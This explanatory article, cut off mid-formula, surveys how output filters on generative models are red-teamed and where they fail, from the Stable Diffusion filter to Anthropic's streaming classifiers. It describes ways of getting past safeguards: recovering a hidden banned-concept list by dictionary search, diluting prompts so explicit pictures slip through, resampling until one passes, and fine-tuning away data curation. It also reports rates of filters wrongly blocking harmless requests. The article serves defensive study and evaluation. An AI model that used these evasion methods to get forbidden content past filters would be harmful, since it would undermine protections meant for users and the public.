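# Red-Teaming Output Filters for Generative Models: How They Are Tested and What They Miss

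## What an output filter does and what it means to test one

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other media in response to a request, called a prompt. An output filter is a separate system that scores the model's output against a policy (no sexual images, say, or no instructions for making weapons) and blocks forbidden content, either before the user sees anything or while the answer is still arriving. Companies that offer generative models to the public often add an input filter, which checks the prompt before the model answers. Both filters are usually classifiers, which are smaller models that developers train on labelled examples to tell forbidden content from permitted content. Classifiers make errors, and people test filters to find them.

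### The path of one request

A question typed into a chatbot goes first to the input filter. If it passes, it goes to the model, which may still refuse because developers train models to decline harmful requests. If the model answers, the answer goes to the output filter and reaches the user only if it passes.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, counted what happens at each of these points. They used 970 test prompts, 720 labeled "harmful" and 250 harmless questions, many with alarming words in them. Jev, a classifier that returns the probability that a text is harmful, screened prompts for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and some of the model's answers. It blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more. Prompts below 0.3 went to the model, and the answer went to the user unchecked. For prompts in between, Jev also scored the model's answer and blocked it at 0.5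 or more.

| Where the prompt ended | Harmful-labelled prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter blocked it | 661 | 1 |
| Model refused | 12 | 3 |
| Output filter blocked the answer | 7 | 6 |
| Answer reached the user | 40 | 240 |
| Total | 720 | 250 |

Nearly all the blocking happened at the input. The output filter stopped only 13 answers, six of them harmless, but most answers never went through it. Of the 280 answers that reached the user, 214 skipped the filter because their prompts scored below 0.3. The counts are also rough, because Cognetti and Krishnamachari detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, and one of the three "refusals" of harmless prompts was really an answer. Answers to prompts labelled harmful are not always harmful, either. A co-author read 40 such answers, which the model had given with no filter running, and judged six of them safe.

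What an output filter receives depends on the product. An image filter normally receives the finished picture. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) shows that the filter supplied with Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, compared each picture with a list of banned concepts and blacked out any picture that came too close to one. A text filter may receive the complete answer or an answer still being written. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of the second kind, built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It produces a new score with every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score passes a limit. That filter received only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an exchange classifier,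 which judges the answer together with the prompt that led to it.

An output filter produces a score for whatever input it receives. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, write this score as t(y), where y is the model's output. The filter blocks the output if t(y) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. Commercial filters may use coarse levels instead of a fine scale. Microsoft's cloud service has four severity levels, from safe to high, for each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), according to its *Content filtering overview*. The default threshold is medium for both prompts and answers, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*.

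A block can take several forms. Microsoft's service returns an error if the filter blocks the prompt. If the filter blocks the answer, the service normally returns no text, or stops partway if it is streaming the answer piece by piece. Anthropic's service returns a response marked "refusal", sometimes after sending part of the answer, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard that part. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model often answers instead, with a notice to the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers in these apps check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

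Tests of the classifier alone would miss cases where the filter doesn't run or where flagged text still gets through. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered, with an error note in the accompanying data that a developer has to know to look for. Sharma and colleagues received one report that appeared to show a complete defeat of their classifiers, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the text.

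### Why developers add a filter to a model that already refuses

People keep finding prompts that get round a model's training, so developers add further layers of protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three layers for the Astra model: trained refusals, safety classifiers around the model, and offline detection of misuse. This approach is usually called defence-in-depth. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, gives the example of a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and content monitors.

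A separate filter is useful partly because developers can change it without changing the model. Ball and Haupt describe a division of labour in which the model stays broadly capable while the filter follows the policy. Anthropic had launched its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions, dangerous or not. In August 2026, it rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own testing, the number of biology questions the system handed to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

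Another advantage of an output filter is that it checks what the model actually wrote, which the prompt only hints at. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, so an input filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocked it. The model's answer scored only 0.03, and the system with an output filter let it through. An output filter can also help when someone gets a forbidden request past an input filter by wording it innocently. It can still check the instructions the model writes in response, unless the user has got the model to disguise those too.

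Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The layers protect less if the holes tend to fall in the same place, and Ball and Haupt give a reason why they might. Developers commonly fine-tune a model so that the filter blocks fewer of its outputs. This often pushes the outputs towards the filter's threshold, where a small error in the score can flip the decision. A model and a filter that each do well alone can therefore do worse together than their separate results suggest.

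None of these layers constrains someone who runs the model on their own hardware. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, and any filter that comes with it is separate code that the user can delete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes disabling such external safeguards as trivial. Developers can instead try to build safety into the parameters, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that developers document such measures only sparsely. Output filters therefore mainly protect hosted systems, where users can send prompts but can't change the code.

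### Errors, jailbreaks and red teams

A false negative is a forbidden output that the filter lets through, such as a working poison recipe that scores 0.3 against a threshold of 0.5. A false positive is a permitted output that the filter blocks. Jev produced one when it gave a score of 0.80 to the model's harmless answer to a question about choking an opponent in judo. Both terms depend only on the output, so a filter that passes a harmless answer to a sinister question has made no mistake.

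A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. An old example is asking the model to play a character who has no rules. If there is an output filter, the jailbreak must both get the model to answer and keep the answer's score below the filter's threshold. Sharma and colleagues worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. A person without expertise who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need correct answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of little help.

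Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, with permission. For example, a company might pay outsiders to get forbidden answers past its filter and report how they did it. The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, when it modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, according to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues' *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). A 2023 US presidential order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues rightly complain that this leaves open which flaws to look for, who should look and how to report the results. In the six exercises they examined, the teams were made up of handpicked experts, crowdworkers or even language models. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Readers therefore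 learn little from a company's statement that it has red-teamed its filter unless they know which prompts the testers tried.

### Prompt-level coverage, on average and at worst

The dependence on prompts can be put exactly. Let D be a distribution of prompts x with outputs y. It fixes how often each prompt turns up and how often the model answers it in each possible way. The prompt-level coverage of a filter on D is the probability that the filter blocks an output, given that the policy forbids that output:

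$$\text{coverage}(D) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,t(y) \ge \tau \;\big|\; y \text{ is forbidden}\,\big]$$

For an exchange classifier, t(x, y) replaces t(y). The formula doesn't include permitted outputs, so a filter that blocks everything has 100% coverage but is useless. Coverage therefore always needs to be reported with a measure of false positives.

If a model gave one fixed output to each prompt, coverage would be a simple share: of the prompts that draw out something forbidden, counted by how often they occur, the part for which the filter blocks it. Real systems usually choose their words partly at random, and the same prompt can bring a refusal on one try and a forbidden answer on the next. So let D(x) be the frequency of prompt x, h(x) the probability that it draws out a forbidden output, and c(x) the probability that the filter blocks such an output when it comes. Then

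$$\text{coverage}(D) = \frac{\sum_x D(x)\,h(x)\,c(x)}{\sum_x D(x)\,h(x)}$$

This is a weighted average of c(x), with most of the weight on prompts that are common and often draw out forbidden material. A rare prompt barely affects the average, however badly the filter performs on it.

An attacker searches for the prompt on which the filter does worst, rather than drawing prompts at random from D, so the quantity that matters is the minimum of c(x) over all prompts with h(x) above zero. This minimum can never be higher than the average, and it can be much lower.

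Suppose ten equally common prompts each always get a forbidden answer from the model. The filter blocks nine of the answers and passes the tenth, so coverage is 90%. The worst case is zero, and anyone who finds the tenth prompt can get its forbidden answer until somebody changes the filter. If that prompt instead accounts for one in a thousand of these requests, coverage rises to 99.9%, but the prompt still works every time. If somebody then posts it on a forum and half of the requests come to use it, coverage drops to 50%, although the filter hasn't changed.

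An attacker can also exploit chance by sending the same prompt repeatedly. Suppose that the model always gives a forbidden answer to some prompt, in varying words, and that the filter has an independent 90% chance of blocking each answer. If the attacker sends the prompt ten times, the probability that at least one answer gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that testers often sample only one output per prompt, especially in work on jailbreaks. Sampling one output from each of many prompts can give a decent estimate of the average, but it reveals very little about what any single prompt will produce on the hundredth try.

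Average performance over ordinary traffic is still the right measure of how well a filter protects the many people who run into forbidden outputs without looking for them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters very effective at reducing accidental harm, while noting that some attacks get past them.

A general guarantee against a determined attacker may be out of reach, at least for input filters that run much faster than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves this limit under a cryptographic assumption. For any language model, the proof constructs a somewhat slower one that behaves almost identically on harmful prompts, along with a source of disguised prompts that trigger the harmful behaviour. No input filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell the disguised prompts from ordinary ones. Since the model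 and the prompts are special constructions, the theorem does not show that any particular product has this weakness. Practical evidence also suggests that a general guarantee is hard to achieve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes slow progress on worst-case robustness, and *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, concludes that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

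## How an image filter compares pictures with banned concepts: the Stable Diffusion case

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022 for anyone to download and run at home. The developers had added a safety filter to the code only three days earlier, without documenting it. Rando and colleagues worked out from the code how the filter operated and where it failed. The filter is now four years old, but outsiders could inspect every step from picture to decision, which they can't do with the filters on today's commercial image generators.

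### From picture to score

The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when the things they represent are similar. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures with captions, so a picture's embedding is usually close to that of a fitting caption. A developer can therefore ban nudity without collecting pictures of it. The filter measures how close each new picture's embedding is to the embedding of the word "nude".

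The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter then works as follows:

1. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the user's prompt.
2. CLIP converts the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. The filter compares this embedding with three "special care" embeddings, all of which stand for children. If the picture matches any of them, the filter adds 0.01 to the scores in the next step.
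4. The filter compares the picture with 17 banned concepts, each of which has its own threshold between 0.18 and 0.22.
5. If any score is above its threshold, the filter replaces the picture with a black one.

In symbols, let v be the picture's embedding, cᵢ the embedding of banned concept i, and τᵢ the threshold for that concept. The filter blocks the picture if, for at least one of the 17 concepts,

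$$\cos(v, c_i) + \delta > \tau_i$$

where δ is 0.01 after a special-care match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a picture scores 0.185 against "nude", which has a threshold of 0.19. It passes. If the picture also matches a special-care concept, the score rises to 0.195 and the filter blocks it. Adding to the score has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds. (The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix has this adjustment the wrong way round. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reproduces the code itself.)

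A cosine similarity of 0.2 can count as a match because, in CLIP, even a picture and an accurate caption usually score well below 0.5. Useful thresholds therefore have to be low, and the developers set them by hand. According to a comment in the code, a stronger filter is also more likely to block harmless pictures.

### Recovering the hidden list

The code contained the banned concepts only as embeddings, and nobody can tell from reading an embedding's 768 numbers that they stand for "nude". Rando and colleagues compare this to the way websites store passwords. A secure website keeps only a hash, which is a scrambled version of the password. A thief who steals the hash can't unscramble it, but can scramble one guess after another until a result matches. This method, called a dictionary attack, works well when the secret is a common word.

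The banned concepts were short English phrases on a predictable subject, so they were easy to guess. Rando and colleagues collected the 10,000 most common English words, several lists of profanities and body parts, and the names of large Reddit forums. They ran these through the same version of CLIP. If a word's embedding had a cosine similarity of 1 with a hidden embedding, they had found the concept. If no word matched exactly, they looked at the ten closest words and tried to combine them into a phrase. Processing the word list took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone can rent for less than a dollar.

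Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 banned concepts exactly, along with two of the three special-care concepts. Their best guesses for the other three had similarities between 0.93 and 0.95. After publishing, they learned that a plain list of the concepts was already online, in an unlinked repository belonging to LAION, the organisation whose dataset Stable Diffusion was trained on. The list confirmed their results and supplied the missing phrases. One of these referred to a child, where they had guessed "naked person". The two phrases had a similarity of 0.93, so the measure can rate phrases as close even when the difference between them matters enormously to any content policy.

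### Violence was never on the list

All 17 banned concepts were sexual, so the filter did not check for violence, gore or other disturbing material. Rando and colleagues found that it let violent pictures through, including violent pictures of children. The special-care concepts did not help, because they only lowered the thresholds for sexual content.

Whether these pictures count as false negatives depends on which policy is the standard. The hidden list permitted them, so the filter was correct to pass them under that policy. But Stable Diffusion also came with a model card, a public description of the model and its intended uses. Boykis quotes the card's list of misuses, which includes "egregious violence and gore". Every gory picture that passed was a false negative by that standard, and the filter's coverage of gore was zero.

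To make the filter block violence, someone would have had to add violent concepts to its banned list. Lowering the thresholds for the existing 17 concepts or using a better version of CLIP would not have been enough. Even with the new concepts, CLIP might not have been able to distinguish gore from, say, a photograph of surgery.

App developers who built on Stable Diffusion had no easy way to discover the gap, which a one-line description of the policy would have revealed. A company making a drawing app for children might have seen the filter block nudity in a few trials and assumed that it blocked gore too.

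### Dilution

The filter also failed on sexual content, which it did target. It blocked many plain requests for nudity but did much worse when the nudity was one detail in a busy scene. Adding extra details to a prompt in this way, which Rando and colleagues call prompt dilution, requires no knowledge of the hidden list. With one such prompt, the model returned explicit pictures that got past the filter about half the time.

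The likely cause is that CLIP produces a single embedding for the whole picture. Everything in the scene influences that embedding, so harmless details can pull it away from the banned concept. A toy example shows the geometry. Suppose the picture's embedding is a mixture of two directions at right angles to each other. The banned direction has weight w, and an unrelated direction, such as buildings or trees, has weight 1 − w. The cosine similarity between the picture and the banned concept is then

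$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}$$

If the picture contains only banned content, w and the cosine are both 1. The cosine is 0.71 at w = 0.5 and 0.24 at w = 0.2.

Real scores are lower, because even a wholly explicit picture doesn't reach a cosine of 1 with a word. It might score 0.25, for example, against a threshold of 0.19. If unrelated scenery then takes half the weight and adds nothing to the score, the score drops to 0.71 × 0.25, or about 0.18, and the picture passes even though its explicit part hasn't changed.

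Real embeddings are more complicated than this. Rando and colleagues did not measure how far the embeddings of their diluted pictures had moved, so the geometric explanation is plausible but untested in their work. They also don't report how many pictures the figure of one half is based on. Even a rough figure of that size is a problem for the filter, because Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and makes a different picture each time a user repeats the prompt. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of getting an explicit picture past the filter, five attempts would have a 97% chance of getting at least one through. The warning that accompanied a black picture suggested trying again with a different prompt or random seed.

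Lowering the thresholds would catch more diluted pictures, but it would also block more harmless ones. Rando and colleagues suggest cutting the picture into parts and checking each part separately. In the toy example, a part that contains only the banned content has w = 1 again, because no scenery dilutes it. However, each additional part adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter checks 16 parts and has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each, it will block about 15% of harmless pictures. They also suggest retraining CLIP so that explicit content weighs more heavily in the embedding, and adding an input filter.

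### Harmless pictures near banned concepts

Some harmless pictures were also too close to a banned concept. Rando and colleagues asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked eight of 15. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. The blocked pictures all matched the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work), and some also matched "uncensored" and "18+".

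This could have happened without anyone at Stability AI intending it, because CLIP had learned to associate one man with a word and the filter reproduced that association. With only fifteen pictures, the true blocking rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The contrast with the other names is more informative, and it suggests that a filter can block some people's pictures more often than others' for reasons unrelated to the policy.

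The filter also produced stranger false positives, matching some abstract images with both a child concept and a nudity concept. Boykis got a black square when she asked for a picture of dolphins. She couldn't find out why, because the filter displayed no reason and the concepts had no names.

### Secrecy and the reporting of failures

Rando and colleagues took most of their advice from computer security, where a long-standing principle is that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. They wanted developers to document their filters, publish the known weaknesses, and give outsiders a contact for reporting new ones.

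The Stable Diffusion team acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the concepts to reduce users' exposure to explicit content. That concern is reasonable, but a link with a warning would have addressed it. Hiding the concepts also provided very little security, since the dictionary search took a minute and dilution worked without the list.

Secrecy is easier to justify for filters on hosted services. Someone who has the filter on their own computer can test as many pictures as they like unnoticed. On a hosted service, every test goes through the company's servers, and a user who triggers hundreds of blocks may lose the account. Keeping the exact thresholds private forces an attacker to make more of these visible attempts. Rando and colleagues object to secrecy here too, because it can conceal censorship. A company can answer much of that objection by publishing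 the forbidden categories and the measured failure rates while keeping the classifier private.

Reporting channels are harder to borrow from computer security. A programmer can often fix a software flaw completely with one correction, but a filter that fails on one prompt usually fails on many similar ones, and a correction may miss them. In June 2026, the BBC's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* described how the security company Mindgard had got gory and sexualised pictures out of ChatGPT. OpenAI made a fix, but the researchers found that small further changes to the prompt still produced such pictures. The BBC sensibly did not publish the prompt. The same concern applies to the public register of filter failures that Rando and colleagues proposed, because a register detailed enough to help defenders may also help attackers. In September 2025,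 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a post on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards.

### Curating the training data instead

Rando and colleagues' boldest recommendation was to remove sensitive material before training. They thought this would probably prevent misuse much more effectively than any output filter, but they didn't test it. Some of the best evidence now comes from biology, where developers have left data about viruses out of the training sets of open-weight models.

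Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with several AISI researchers in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein language model learns to predict missing building blocks in proteins, much as a text model learns to predict missing words. The team trained such models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and compared models of the same size.

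Leaving out the viral proteins worked. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about equally well on the rest. The gap grew with model size. For the largest model, the average correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.124. For models below 650 million parameters, the team found no significant drop on this task. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses.

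The team then fine-tuned the filtered models by training them further on the proteins missing from their original training data, which restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, the computing time cost less than $80. That excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant protein data is public. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls the method "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

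The results are also limited because the team trained each model only once, used a single model design, and measured skill at predicting viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also found, according to its summary, that fine-tuning can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered language models resisted fine-tuning for longer, up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even this much fine-tuning would cost less than $100. The filtered language models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool.

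None of these studies tested image generators, so applying their findings to Stable Diffusion takes some guesswork. Rando and colleagues were probably right that data curation protects open-weight models better than a filter does, because undoing curation takes at least some money, data and skill, while deleting a downloaded filter takes almost none. Curation is still weak protection if undoing it costs anywhere near $100.

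On a hosted service, users normally can't retrain the model, so a gap in its training data should last longer. But many image products let users upload pictures for editing, and an uploaded picture could supply the missing material. Curating the training data also has trouble preventing banned pictures that combine permitted subjects. A model trained on real photographs of a politician and of arrests may be able to fake that politician's arrest. A company that wants to stop such fakes needs to check requests or finished pictures, however carefully it has chosen its training data.

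### Output checks in current image products

OpenAI now uses both methods. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes filtering the training data and then checking each request several times. A language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and also checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

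The safety reasoning model takes in both text and images, and OpenAI trained it to reason about the user's intent and content policies. This is very different from measuring an image's distance to 17 phrases. The model could in principle notice a small forbidden detail in a crowded scene, although the card includes no separate test of dilution.

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The table gives the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release. The last column, calculated from the previous two, shows blocked prompts as a share of all prompts that ended in a block or an unsafe picture.

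| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Blocked, as share of blocked and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
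| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

About one prompt in 92 (1.1%) produced an unsafe picture that reached the user, compared with 1.41% for Flare, the other model in the release, and 1.64% for the earlier Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they may be due to chance.

The headline figure of 1.09% makes the safeguards look better than the last column does, because most of the test prompts led to a safe picture, which left nothing for an output filter to catch. Among the prompts about wrongdoing that didn't lead to a safe picture, more than a fifth got an unsafe picture through. Even the last column probably overstates how well the safeguards work. OpenAI counts every blocked prompt as an unsafe picture prevented, including prompts stopped before the system had made a picture, some of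 which might have led to harmless ones. The published figures also don't separate the output check from earlier checks, so they don't show how well it would do alone.

Some categories are also small. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. Even with no failures in 39 attempts, the true failure rate on such prompts could be as high as about 7%. OpenAI cautions that its automated labels may contain errors and that the results apply to a fixed set of test prompts.

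The card doesn't say how often the system over-blocks, meaning that it blocks harmless requests or pictures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives a rate for an earlier product. With its checks on prompts and finished pictures switched on, that system produced unsafe pictures 4.5% of the time and wrongly refused requests 5.9% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the unsafe rate fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. OpenAI has since changed how it judges whether a picture is unsafe, so the 2025 and 2026 failure rates aren't directly comparable.

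OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports usage of 4 billion pictures a week. At that scale, a filter that wrongly blocked just one harmless picture for every thousand it let through would block about 4 million harmless pictures a week.

Google publishes less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists dataset filtering and product-level safety filtering among its safeguards but gives no blocking or over-blocking rates for pictures. It refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* for further safety details. The figures there are changes relative to an older model, and the one for unjustified refusals covers the model's answers to borderline prompts, not the filtering of generated pictures.

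Complaints from developers provide a little of the missing information. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer reported that the output check had rejected pictures as sexual although ChatGPT accepted the same kind of request. On Google's forum, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro* reports that the filter blocked pictures of ordinary sleepwear for a fashion business. People post when something goes wrong, so these complaints can't show how common the problem is.

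## How text filters judge an answer while it is being written

Chatbots normally show an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that waited for the full answer would leave the screen empty until then, and one that checked the answer after the user had read it would be too late. Early text filters for chatbots labelled only finished answers, and some of today's streaming filters, which check text as it is written, were developed from them.

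### Guard models for finished answers

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Many follow the pattern that Inan, Upasani and colleagues set in *Llama Guard* (2023). The moderation tools available at the time came from policing online posts. Each applied one fixed policy, and none distinguished a user's question from a model's answer.

Llama Guard's prompt has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's answer, the conversation itself, and the format for the verdict. Llama Guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the numbers of any categories violated. One of the paper's examples has a safe question from a user about how to buy a tiger in America and an unsafe answer from the chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo.

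A filter also needs a score to compare with a threshold. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, so the probability that the verdict's first token is "unsafe" can serve as the score.

Meta's in-house red team labelled 13,997 prompts and answers, three quarters of which went into training. To make the model follow the list of categories in its prompt, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the category an example violated from the list and relabelled the example "safe". A developer could then change the policy by editing the list. The data included 4,292 answers about criminal planning but only 96 about suicide and self-harm. The quarter not used for training would contain about 24 of those 96, which is very few for testing a self-harm filter.

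Newer guards use far more data. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of guards that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on more than 1.19 million examples. The team added a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies allow and others forbid. Models with safety training rarely write forbidden answers, so the team got most of its unsafe examples from models without it. The team also paired dangerous questions with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign.

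OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two large open-weight models that reason step by step about a policy before giving a label. The developer supplies the policy with each request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where speed matters less than an explanation. This kind of reasoning takes a lot of computing. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total computing to safety reasoning in some launches.

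Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, instead built a guard with only 0.3 billion parameters. It scores every category in one pass without writing out a verdict, which makes it up to 17 times faster to respond than guards of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Its average F1 on prompts was 87.7, against 89.4 for the best larger guard. (F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a filter misses harm or raises false alarms.) GLiGuard reads a text in both directions at once, so each new word changes how it represents the earlier ones. This suits finished text, but to check an answer as it is being written, GLiGuard would have to reprocess the text from the beginning each time more arrived.

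A guard that is larger or that reasons isn't necessarily better. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, ran several guards on the same English answers. Qwen3Guard, with 4 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 83.7, while the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, with 21 billion, had 80.8. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, had 68.1, but it flagged far fewer harmless prompts than the other two.

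### Training data from a written list

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show in more detail how developers build a filter for a narrow and dangerous subject. Sharma and colleagues started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include obtaining restricted chemicals and producing them in quantity. The allowed topics include the chemistry of cooking, batteries and water treatment. They also include crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this filter was meant only for chemical weapons and other safeguards would have to cover other crimes.

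A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for each category, and another model removed any refusals. The team created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, changing the standing instructions that came with them, and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Using more of these transformations generally made the classifier more robust, as did more training data and a larger underlying model.

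The team also automated part of the red-teaming by giving a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks and having it devise new ones, including attacks that spread a request over several turns. These attacks improved the classifiers that human red-teamers later tested. Sharma and colleagues left the automated attacks out of a later version aimed only at chemical weapons. Many of the supposedly harmless examples that came with the attacks were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the training data less clear.

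Including examples from the permitted half of the constitution, such as those about soap and fireworks, improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. These examples help a filter catch chemical weapons because Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that kept false positives below a fixed limit. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to stay under that limit, and a high threshold lets more forbidden answers through.

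Classifiers worked best when the team built them from a model trained only to predict text. This was because models that had already been through safety training had learned a broader definition of harm, which conflicted with the narrow one in the constitution.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

The simplest way to turn a guard model into a streaming filter is to rerun it whenever another piece of the answer arrives. Each run reads the whole answer so far, so the amount of computation grows quickly. If the guard runs every 32 tokens on a 1,024-token answer, it reads 32 tokens, then 64, and so on up to 1,024, for a total of 16,896 tokens, more than 16 times the length of the answer. Zhao and colleagues timed this arrangement and found that the running time rose steeply with answer length. Larger pieces reduce the number of runs, but either the user waits longer or more text goes out unchecked.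 NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software checks every 200 tokens by default, according to Manohararajah and Thangarasa.

Sharma and colleagues avoided the repeated reading by adding a small layer, called a value head, that computes a score from the classifier's internal state after every token. The classifier saves its work on earlier tokens, so it processes each one only once. A version that generated its verdict as text, as Llama Guard does, was somewhat more accurate, but the value head made streaming simpler.

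The training examples had one label for each complete answer, and the classifier had to produce a score at every token. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it to predict, from whatever part of the answer it had received, whether the *whole* answer would turn out to be harmful. Let the answer have n tokens, let u be 1 if the whole answer is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted, and let pₖ be the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that u is 1. Training minimises this loss:

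$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{BCE}(u, p_k)$$

$$\text{BCE}(u, p) = -u\log p - (1-u)\log(1-p)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalises confident mistakes. If the answer is forbidden, the penalty is about 0.1 for an estimated probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for an estimate of 0.1. The loss adds up this penalty over every token, so the classifier reduces its loss by recognising a harmful answer early. The other term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps keep the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely.

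After token k, the value head outputs a logit zₖ, which can be any real number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it into a probability. Setting pₖ = σ(zₖ) doesn't match how the filter works in use, because the filter cuts an answer off the first time its score crosses the threshold. Suppose a harmless answer scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 at five successive points, and the threshold is 0.5. The last score alone would let the answer through, but in a stream the filter cuts it off at the third point. The user never receives the rest, so the lower scores that would have followed can't reverse the decision. *NExT-Guard* (2026) applies the same rule when it tests streaming filters, counting an answer as unsafe if the filter triggers at any point.

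Sharma and colleagues built this rule into the training by using the cumulative maximum, which is the highest score so far:

$$p_k = \max_{j \le k}\, \sigma(z_j)$$

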